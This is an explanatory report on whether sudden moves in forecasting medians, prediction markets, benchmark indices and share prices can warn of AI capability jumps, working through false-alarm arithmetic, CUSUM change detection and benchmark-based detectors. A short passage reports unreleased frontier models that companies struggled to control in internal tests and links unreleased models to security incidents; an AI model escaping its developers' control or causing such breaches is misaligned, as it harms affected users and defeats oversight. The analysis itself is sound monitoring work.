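# Sudden Shifts in Aggregate Forecasts as Early Warnings of AI Capability Jumps

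## What counts as a warning, and where news of an AI advance first shows

An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts of the same thing into one number, such as the median answer on a forecasting website or the price of a bet. Several organisations publish aggregate forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), on questions such as when a machine will match people at most kinds of work, or which company will have the best model next month. Others publish running scores of what AI models can already do, and stock exchanges publish prices that depend partly on how investors expect the technology to fare. These numbers change far more often than official assessments appear, so a sudden move in one of them might give governments, companies or the public early warning of an unexpected advance, while they still have time to prepare.

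Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company began using internally in February 2026, reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The programmers who maintain that software had good reason to want a few weeks' notice to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, argues that yearly assessments will come too late if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. It calls for analysts to track several indicators in real time, using systems that can both extend a trend and detect a break in it.

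### Four running numbers

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users for probabilities and dates and shows the median of their answers, weighted toward recent ones, as the "community prediction". Anyone can sign up and contribute, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. At one point in 2026, the community prediction for the announcement of the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. About 1,900 people had forecast, and the displayed range ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The prediction can change at any time because users can revise or withdraw their forecasts until the question closes.

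The community prediction can also change when nobody has learned anything. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters predict 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws and the other two keep their forecasts, the community prediction falls to 50%. One departure would barely change the prediction on a question with 1,900 forecasters, but some of the site's questions about the world after general AI have fewer than 20.

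In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a stated event happens. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a probability of about 30%, and any trade can change it. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former technology chief of Metaculus surveyed the two big public markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, and counted about $25 million in trading on which company would have the top AI model on a given date. Kalshi, for instance, runs a weekly market on the best AI models and settles it by the ranking on Arena, a website where visitors vote between models' answers, so traders in that market are forecasting which models voters will prefer a few days ahead.

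Benchmark scores measure performance on fixed sets of test tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which it has set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI scores a model only once it has at least four benchmark results, and each new result can slightly shift older models' scores because all the data are fitted jointly. Leaderboards rank models by score. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and took second place, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

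A known weakness of these scores is that developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. Even without such tuning, a score may overstate how well a model does real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, not even the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

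Share prices and bond yields (the yearly return a buyer gets at today's price) change within seconds during trading hours. They are the broadest of the signals, which makes them the hardest to interpret. Linford (2026) reported in *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* that the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology firms, lost about $1.8 trillion in value in early November 2026, just after US voters approved dozens of local limits on data centres. The vote changed investors' expectations of how fast and how cheaply companies could build, without making any model better or worse that week.

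### A jump, a release and a change of mind

A capability jump is an advance in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the prior trend implied. "Larger" and "earlier" describe the same gap in different units. Suppose a company's best models have gained 12 points a year on some index, and its new model scores 6 points above that trend. Six points is half a year's gain, so the model reached its score six months earlier than the trend implied.

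Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented candidate. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, using mostly internal benchmarks, and plotted the scores of its leading models over time. Its researchers fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. They found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where they put the break between the lines. The range is wide because the trend is based on only a few models and because few existing benchmarks were hard enough to measure the newest one precisely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, gives its estimate of the jump in its title and raises two doubts. Anthropic may simply have used more computing power than usual on a larger model, in which case progress could slow towards the old pace with later models. It may also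 optimise more heavily for its internal tests than for public ones. The jump itself seems well established, given what the model did to real software, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

A model's public release is a separate event, on a date the company chooses. Anthropic never gave Mythos Preview a general release in that form, and instead provided it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. A release can also come without a jump. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, matched the older GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis' tests at about 15% of the cost per task. The lower cost is a real advance for paying users, but Sol did not raise the limit of what models can do.

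Opinion about the future, by contrast, can swing without news from any laboratory, as the Nasdaq did. Many contracts that look like bets on AI progress are bets on when a company will release a model. If the price of "new model out by 30 June" jumps, traders have probably picked up a hint about the launch date, but they may not know whether the model is any good.

### From the training run to the front page

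News of an advance starts with a few people and can take weeks to become public, as it did with Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that the model would be very strong. This worried them enough that, for the first time, they held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Before release, government organisations and outside testers, including Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, examined the model. The news leaked on 26 March, when Fortune published *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. It confirmed the model and said that some early customers already had it. The system card followed on 7 April.

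So the public first heard about the model 30 days after internal use began and 12 days before the official announcement. Developers have also tested other unreleased models under code names on Arena, where any visitor could use one without knowing who had made it.

The table below shows where each signal could first reflect the news. It assumes that reporters notice a leak or an anonymous trial. If they don't, the release itself is the first public report, and everything above it in the table comes before any public report.

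| Stage | Who has the news | What could first move | Timing against the first public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training result | A research team | Market or share prices, if an insider trades | Leads |
| Internal use | Company staff | The same, and community predictions if staff drop hints | Leads |
| Outside testing | Evaluators, early customers, some officials | The same, with more people able to talk | Leads |
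| Leak or anonymous trial | Anyone paying attention | Prediction-market prices, Arena votes, then community predictions | Coincides |
| Release | The public | Share prices of the company's rivals and suppliers | Lags |
| Independent evaluation | The public | Public benchmark indices and leaderboard ranks | Lags |
| Wide press coverage | People who do not follow AI | Forecasts by casual users | Lags |

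Public benchmark indices are poor early warnings of a single model because someone has to test the model and publish the result first. Anthropic could compute its own index before release, but that helped only Anthropic and the people it told. Community predictions can move sooner, but the median responds slowly when only a few well-informed forecasters update and the rest don't change their earlier forecasts.

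Prediction markets are probably the best placed to show news of an AI advance first, because people with private knowledge can profit from it. But early on, this only works if someone has opened a market on the right question and other people are trading in it. The survey in Asterisk concludes that public markets help readers monitor risks they already know about but do not detect new ones, since "a story must already be quite large to attract enough traders". For example, a week before the Omicron variant hit, Kalshi's traders put a 3% chance on German COVID-19 cases passing 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, and they did pass. Kalshi's COVID markets averaged only about $8,000 in trading, so the example is weak evidence about busy markets but a fair guide to questions few people bet on. The survey also argues that the existing AI markets are too poor in quality to guide anyone's decisions.

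The early stages of this path had become more important by late 2026 because the gap between internal and public models had grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and that the companies had struggled to control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

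These accounts are anonymous and come from people with strong feelings about their employers, but public results support the central claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. When OpenAI announced the launch of *GPT-6 Astra*, it said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A model's work, and any harm it causes, can become public before the model is released. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking security incidents, including the hack of the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

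A wider gap can make a warning more likely, because prices and forecasts have more weeks to reflect what staff, testers and customers know. But if companies never release their best models, outside evaluators may have nothing to test, and a public index can stay on trend while capability inside the laboratory runs well ahead of it. Sarma and colleagues think the best leading indicator of a jump is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They think the companies should measure this themselves, because outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

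### Scoring a signal

Lead time is the time between a signal's move and the first public report of the event. The choice of end point affects whether a signal counts as a warning. If the price of a contract on Mythos had jumped on 30 March, the jump would have come eight days before the official announcement but four days after the story in Fortune, so it would not have warned anyone who follows the news.

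Forecasts can help busy people decide which public stories to take seriously, a real benefit that this strict standard leaves out. The survey in Asterisk describes how its writer learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020, when newspapers had been covering the virus for weeks, and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. A government with analysts on staff needs this help less.

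Three more measures describe how often a signal is right. Recall is the share of events that did happen for which the signal gave a warning beforehand. Precision is the share of warnings that the event then followed. The false alarm rate is the share of periods without an event in which the signal nevertheless gave a warning. Imagine ten months in which an analyst watched one signal:

| Month | Capability jump reported? | Signal moved? | Result |
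|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Correctly quiet |
| 2 | Yes | 20 days before | Warning |
| 3 | No | Yes | False alarm |
| 4 | No | No | Correctly quiet |
| 5 | Yes | 2 days after | Miss |
| 6 | No | No | Correctly quiet |
| 7 | Yes | 3 days before | Warning |
| 8 | No | Yes | False alarm |
| 9 | No | No | Correctly quiet |
| 10 | Yes | 12 days before | Warning |

The signal preceded three of the four jumps, so recall is 75%. Three of its five warnings were good, so precision is 60%. It also moved in two of the six months without a jump, a false alarm rate of 33%. The median lead time among the good warnings is 12 days. Real jumps are much rarer than four in ten months, which lowers precision even if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same.

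We therefore need to know three things about any proposed warning signal: whether it moved before the public report, how often it missed an advance, and how often it gave a false alarm. Most people who are enthusiastic about forecasts as alarms consider only the first, usually citing one or two favorable charts.

Whether a forecast gave early warning of a jump depends on how the analyst defines a warning. An analyst who counts every change of five percentage points will catch more jumps but raise more false alarms than one who waits for twenty. The analyst also has to decide how long before a jump a change can occur and still count as a warning. Without a limit, a price rise in January could count as a warning of almost any jump later that year. The analyst should make both choices before the events, because anyone who already knows the dates of the jumps can find a rule that would have caught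 them all.

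## How much forecasts move by chance, and how often alarms are false

To choose between a threshold of five points and one of twenty, an analyst needs to know how much a good forecast moves in ordinary times. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer for strictly calibrated forecasts, meaning those that always equal the true chance of the event given the information available at the time. Real forecasts fall short of this, but it is a useful benchmark.

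### The expected amount of movement

If forecasters expect their number to be higher next week, they should raise it today. The expected next value of a calibrated forecast is therefore its current value, whatever its earlier values were. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The martingale property determines how much a forecast should move in total, on average. If a question stands at probability p and will end at 1 (Yes) or 0 (No), the variance of its final value is p(1 − p). Because successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, the squares of all the changes until the question resolves also add up to p(1 − p) on average.

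*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives an example with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total squared movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

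A question at 50% with a year to run should thus produce a total squared movement of 0.25. Spread evenly over 52 weeks, that gives a typical weekly change of about 7 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, an alarm triggered by a move of five points in either direction would sound in nearly half of all weeks, while one triggered by a move of twenty would sound about once in five years. For a question at 5%, the typical weekly change is about 3 points. News arrives unevenly, so actual forecasts have more quiet weeks and more large moves than a bell curve would produce.

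Augenblick and Rabin use the equality to test whether people change their minds too much. If a question starts at 50%, its total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 5, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.25, the most the equality allows. A longer proof lowers the cutoff to 2.07, but that still equals 207 changes of ten points, so one jumpy chart is almost never proof of excessive movement. The test is more useful when an analyst pools many questions and compares their average movement with their average drop in uncertainty. The rule of thumb is to pool enough questions for a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 63 questions if each starts at 5%.

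Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These people's forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on Betfair, a large sports betting exchange, showed almost no excess movement after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The 20% figure is for individuals, and taking the median of many people's forecasts probably cancels some of the excess.

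In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This makes forecasts less useful as an alarm, because they move too much on rumours and too little on decisive news.

### How often a long shot reaches 50%

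If a calibrated forecast starts at p and an alarm sounds when it reaches a higher level q, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most p/q. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) proves this in a few lines. Suppose an observer stops watching when the forecast first reaches q, or at resolution if it never does. A calibrated forecast is a martingale, and a rule for when to stop cannot change a martingale's average, so the last number the observer sees is still p on average. If the forecast reaches q with probability r, that average is at least r × q, because the last number is at least q in those cases and at least zero in all others. Since the average is p, r is at most p/q.

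Suppose there are 40 questions about possible AI advances, each with a forecast of 5%. On average, two will resolve Yes and at most four will ever reach 50%. A government that acted each time one of these forecasts reached 50% would be wrong about half the time, even if the forecasters made no mistakes.

The table gives the averages for other thresholds, assuming that the forecasts move smoothly and never leap over the threshold.

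| Alarm threshold | Questions that reach it | Resolve Yes | Resolve No | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |

If forecasts move smoothly, precision equals the threshold. The averages hold even if the questions are related, but related questions tend to cross the threshold together. Most questions about AI respond to the same news, so an analyst might see no question reach 50% for several years and then a dozen reach it in a month.

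The same bound applies to markets with several candidates, such as those on which company will have the top AI model. The candidates' probabilities add up to 100%, so on average at most two companies per market ever reach 50%, and at most five ever reach 20%. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, calls a result of this kind the "serious candidates principle" and compares it with prices from the 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination.

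*The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) offers a much larger test, using the live win probabilities that the sports broadcaster ESPN publishes during games. In November 2019, for example, ESPN gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers, but the Bulls lost. Even a perfect model would produce many such collapses. If neither team starts with more than a 90% chance of winning, a perfect model will give the eventual loser a 90% chance at some point in about 11% of games.

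Pipping-Gamón and Wyner derive a false-alarm rate for single questions. Among smoothly moving forecasts that start at p and resolve No, the share that reached a threshold q is p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q. For a start of 5% and a threshold of 50%, this gives 5.3%, or two of the 38 failures in the example above. They compared the theory with 1,848 American football games and 8,276 basketball games. The football games showed no clear departure from it. In basketball, 6.3% of games had collapses so severe that the theory predicts them in only 5%, so even a feed with hundreds of updates per game gave somewhat more false alarms than predicted.

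Prediction markets tend to overprice long shots. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) analysed more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi and found that cheap ones pay out far less often than their buyers need to break even. Of forty contracts priced at 5 cents, for example, two would have to pay out for buyers to break even, but fewer would tend to do so. For an analyst estimating a long shot's starting probability, the rate at which contracts at that price have paid out is therefore a better guide than the price itself.

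### News that arrives all at once

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still give no warning. In the earlier example of 40 questions at 5%, if nobody outside the laboratories learns anything before the official announcements, every forecast stays at 5% until the day it resolves. Two then jump to 100% and the other 38 drop to zero. The expected squared movement per question is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, which equals the theoretical value, p(1 − p). There are no false alarms, but recall is zero because no forecast moved before the news was public.

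Pipping-Gamón and Wyner correct their formula for this case by separating out the forecasts that first reach the threshold when the outcome becomes known. Analysts scoring warnings should do the same, because a chart of such a question shows, near the date of the event, a sharp rise that is easy to mistake for foresight.

Forecasts can give lead time only if some of the news gets out early. Suppose rumours circulate about two of the 40 questions, one true and one false. Calibrated forecasters would raise both to 50% and lower the other 38 to about 2.6%, since one Yes remains among them. An alarm at 50% would then have 50% precision and 50% recall. More skilful forecasters could not raise the recall, because they would have no information about the second advance. Long warnings are consistent with this arithmetic, but they depend on leaks, tests and hints of the kind that preceded the announcement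 of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why arrival dates slip

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are dates, and dates move even when no one changes their mind. Suppose forecasters believe that general AI, if it has not already arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then 13.5 years, so in January 2027 their median date would be the middle of 2040. If general AI does not arrive in 2027, the chance is still 5% a year and the median wait is still 13.5 years, so in January 2028 their median date would be the middle of 2041.

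Radioactive atoms behave the same way, since an atom that has survived for a century has the same half-life ahead of it as a new one. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applies this idea to the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and notes that only an exponential curve has this property. If forecasters think every date in the next 20 years is equally likely, the median slips by only six months in a quiet year. If they are torn between "very soon" and "not for decades", a quiet year makes "very soon" less likely, and the median can slip by more than a year.

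An analyst can correct for this by taking last year's full forecast, removing the probability assigned to the time that has since passed, scaling the rest back up to 100% and finding the new median. The difference between that median and forecasters' current one is the real change of opinion. In the 5% example, a median that still stood at the middle of 2040 in January 2028 would look unchanged on a chart, even though forecasters would have raised the yearly chance to about 5.4%.

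Questions with a fixed deadline need a similar correction. If the chance of arrival is 5% a year, the chance of arrival within four years is 18.5%. After one year without an arrival, the chance for the remaining three years is 14.3%. A price that stays at 18.5% through that year therefore reflects some news in favour of an early arrival.

Even after correction, it is harder to tell when a date has moved too much than when a probability has. A probability must stay between 0 and 100%, which limits how much it should move in total. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no such limit exists for a forecast of an expected value unless one knows how uncertain the forecasters were at the start. If forecasters update rationally, the total squared movement equals, on average, the reduction in variance. An expected date with a standard deviation of ten years could therefore make ten separate swings of about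 three years each. The equality does not strictly apply to the medians that Metaculus displays, but similar caution is warranted. Its displayed range for general AI spans more than eight years, so a shift of a year or two could easily be ordinary movement.

### Slow medians and thin markets

So far we have assumed that the forecast responds to news immediately. An aggregate usually takes longer because its participants act one by one.

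Metaculus's community prediction is a weighted median of each person's most recent forecast. Metaculus numbers these forecasts from oldest (1) to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n, so on a question with N forecasters, roughly √N people must submit or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially.

The question on general AI has about 1,900 forecasters, so √N is about 44, and the newest 44 forecasts carry about 40% of the total weight. If 44 people revise sharply upward, the median moves to about the 84th percentile of everyone else's forecasts, which is a large change. If only the five best-informed people revise, it moves to the 53rd percentile, which hardly anyone would notice. The median of a small question is too easily moved. With 20 forecasters, the newest five carry more than half the weight and can move the median to any value.

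How long 44 updates take depends on the news. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) examined 650 Metaculus questions, which received an average of 893 forecasts each over 145 days. At that pace, about six a day, 44 updates would take about a week. But forecasts arrive in bursts, typically after relevant news comes out. The community prediction therefore responds more slowly before a public report, when it could still give early warning, than after one.

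Old forecasts add to the delay. By default, Metaculus sends a reminder and then withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. On a ten-year question, a forecast can therefore stand for a year after its owner stopped paying attention. Forecasters can also reaffirm an old forecast with a single click, which gives it the weight of a new one even if they haven't checked the news.

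Thin trading makes market prices a less reliable signal. *Prediction Markets and Information Cascades*, a set of lecture notes, defines the spread as the gap between the lowest price any seller will accept and the highest any buyer will pay, and notes that wide spreads make markets poor at combining information. Suppose buyers offer 5 cents for a contract and sellers ask 15. A trader who learns something that raises the true chance from 7% to 13% has no reason to trade, so the price does not move. Later, one person buys at 15 cents and another sells at 5. The chart of the last traded price then shows a rise and fall of ten points, even though neither trader had new information. The midpoint between the two offers is a better signal than the last trade, and a price move based on only a few contracts is weak evidence.

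### Adding up small changes

When an aggregate responds slowly, important news can appear as a run of small changes in the same direction, none of which would trigger an alarm alone. A standard statistical tool for detecting such runs is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory behind it.

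CUSUM scores each new observation by the logarithm of how many times more probable it would be after a change than before one. Scores average below zero before a change and above zero after it. The procedure adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and sounds an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose an analyst scales the weekly changes in a forecast so that in ordinary weeks they average zero with a standard deviation of one. To detect a shift to an average of one, the analyst subtracts one half from each change and keeps a running total. Six weekly changes of 1.4, 0.9, −0.3, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2 would take the total to 0.9, 1.3, 0.5, 1.6, 2.6 and 3.3. The total passes an alarm threshold of 3 in the sixth week, although none of the changes was unusual on its own.

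A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later, or two months if the data are daily. A threshold of 1 would have detected it faster, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112, well before the rise.

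The theory also shows how much delay an analyst must accept. For the best possible procedure, the average delay is roughly the logarithm of the average wait between false alarms, divided by a measure of how different the data look before and after the change. For a bell curve whose average shifts by d standard deviations, that measure is d²/2. With weekly data the formula gives these delays:

| Shift in the average weekly change | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one false alarm in 20 years |
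|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 32 weeks | 56 weeks |
| One standard deviation | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Two standard deviations | 2 weeks | 3.5 weeks |

The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, so the middle column especially is approximate. Making false alarms 20 times rarer less than doubles the detection delay, whereas a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. CUSUM therefore works well for detecting large, lasting changes but is poorly suited to giving a few days' notice of a subtle one.

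CUSUM detects lasting drift, which a calibrated forecast never has, because its expected next change is always zero. If a price already reflects all the news, adding up its past changes gives no further information. CUSUM is useful for aggregates that lag behind the news, such as a Metaculus median that only a few people have updated, and for benchmark scores, which do follow trends.

Change-point methods can also make the aggregate more accurate. Hassoun and colleagues estimated when the distribution of forecasts on each question had last changed, and gave more weight to forecasts made since then. The resulting median had an average squared error of 0.137, compared with 0.143 for a plain median of all forecasts. Reducing the weight of older forecasts at a steady rate did worse than the plain median, at 0.151, so responding faster doesn't help if much of the response is to noise. On some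 questions the crowd moved in the wrong direction, and the new median moved with it.

### Rare jumps and frequent checks

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose capability jumps happen twice a year and an analyst checks a signal every week. The signal warns before half of the jumps and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. In a year it produces, on average, one true warning and 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false ones, so only 1/3.5, or 29%, of its warnings are true.

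| What changes | True warnings a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 2 | 2.5 | 44% |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Jumps happen once in two years | 0.25 | 2.6 | 9% |
| Checks are daily, with the same 5% rate per check | 1 | 18 | 5% |

Catching every jump would help less than cutting the false alarm rate to 1%. As the last row shows, a false alarm rate means little without a time period. A rate of 5% per week is tolerable, but 5% per day produces a false alarm about every three weeks.

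Watching more signals produces more false alarms unless the analyst also raises the thresholds. With ten independent signals, each with a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm in 40% of quiet weeks, or about 20 weeks a year. Requiring two particular signals to trigger together would cut the rate to 0.25% if they were independent. But the same rumour can move a Metaculus median and a Kalshi price on the same afternoon, in which case the second move is hardly independent confirmation.

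The true recall of such a signal, meaning the share of jumps it precedes, is unknown in advance and slow to estimate because jumps are rare. At two jumps a year, two years of records contain only four. If the signal preceded two of them, its estimated recall is 50%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%.

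## Detecting faster progress in benchmark scores and leaderboards

An analyst can use a method such as CUSUM to look for the point where a trend in benchmark scores steepens. But a single benchmark rarely tracks progress for more than a few years, because models score near zero when it is too hard for them and near 100% when it is too easy. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and tested how well a simple detector could find a speed-up on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks in the same way but uses a different numerical scale.

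### One scale from many tests

Ho and colleagues give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α determines how steeply scores change around that point.

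A large jump in a benchmark's percentage score need not mean a large jump in capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 1.0 would score 1%, and one at 1.5 would score 5%. A model at 2.5 would score 50%, and one at 3.0 would score 82%. Capability rises by half a unit in both cases, but the score rises by 4 percentage points in the first and 32 in the second.

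The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues use least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit these scores. The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

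The fit uses no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers repeated the fit 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimated overall pace therefore depends fairly little on which benchmarks are included.

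A single score can still hide differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra's 166 on the ECI combines a record 170 on mathematics with 164 on software engineering, where Lee found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A jump in one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, might barely move the index.

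### A detector with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues first tested their detector on artificial data, where they knew when progress sped up. They simulated hundreds of models over about ten years, with capability rising steadily until a set date and then twice as fast. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and estimated capabilities from the scores as they would with real data.

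The detector uses frontier models, which are those that set a new record when they come out. It fits a line with one bend, estimating the date of the bend and the slope on either side. It raises an alarm if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

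The detector also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

Suppose progress speeds up in 100 of 1,000 periods and the detector catches 90% of those speed-ups, giving 90 true alarms. With a 38% false positive rate, it also gives 342 false alarms in the other 900 periods. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a real speed-up from 10% to 21% (90/432). The table shows this probability after an alarm for the whole range of false positive rates, with the detection rate held at 90%.

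| False positive rate | Chance of a speed-up after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

The absence of an alarm is more informative here than an alarm, provided the detector catches 90% of accelerations. That rate is optimistic if the threshold is a ratio of 2, because random error will put the estimated ratio below 2 about half the time when the pace has exactly doubled.

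### Why a change of trend shows up late

When progress speeds up, benchmark scores rise above the old trend line only gradually. Suppose the ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and the pace doubles. The best model would be only 1.2 points above the old line after one month and 3.5 points above it after three. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model reached 5.6 points above the line. At the doubled pace, it would take almost five months for a typical record-setting model to score that high. Record-setting models have come out every 53 days on average, so an analyst would have about three new data points by then.

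An analyst who pools several models can act sooner, but must estimate a slope from a short period of data. If models arrive at a steady rate, the error in the fitted slope is inversely proportional to the 3/2 power of the time observed, because a longer period both spreads the points out and adds more of them. The time needed to detect a given change therefore grows with the 2/3 power of the noise. Eight times as much noise should make detection take four times as long, and the simulations found almost exactly that increase.

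By the same reasoning, an eightfold acceleration should be much quicker to detect than a twofold one, but in the simulations the size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised Ho and colleagues. With so many false positives, noise may have triggered some of the early alarms. If so, the estimate of two to three months is too optimistic.

A sudden step up is easier to see than a change of pace, because a single model can score far above the trend line. Even so, the step was not immediately clear in 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI's trend line for older models has an upper limit of about 137.7 for mid-September that year. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini came out on 12 September and scored 135.8 and 136.6, within the limit. The full o1 scored 142.7 on 17 December, well above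 a limit that had risen to 139.2. An alarm based on that limit would have sounded three months after the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI calculated these scores and trend lines two years later, with far more data than anyone had at the time.

In practice, detection took much longer. Epoch AI had no index to monitor until it introduced the ECI in October 2025. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on the historical data, it placed the acceleration around April 2024. The frontier had risen by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, a 1.95-fold increase. This was just below their threshold of 2, so the detector missed the best-known acceleration in the record, even when run about a year and a half after it began. With older models added, the estimated increase was only 1.7-fold.

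Some observers noticed faster progress sooner by looking at less data. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on software tasks that year had been about 50% faster than the historical rate. But he had thought much faster progress was possible, and he saw no very large jumps.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later made a stronger case. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and compared how well they predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Their higher start may also explain why Ho and colleagues' bend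 falls five months before the first reasoning model. A bent line without a gap cannot jump to a higher level, so it has to steepen early to get there.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Acceleration in those areas may not extend to other work.

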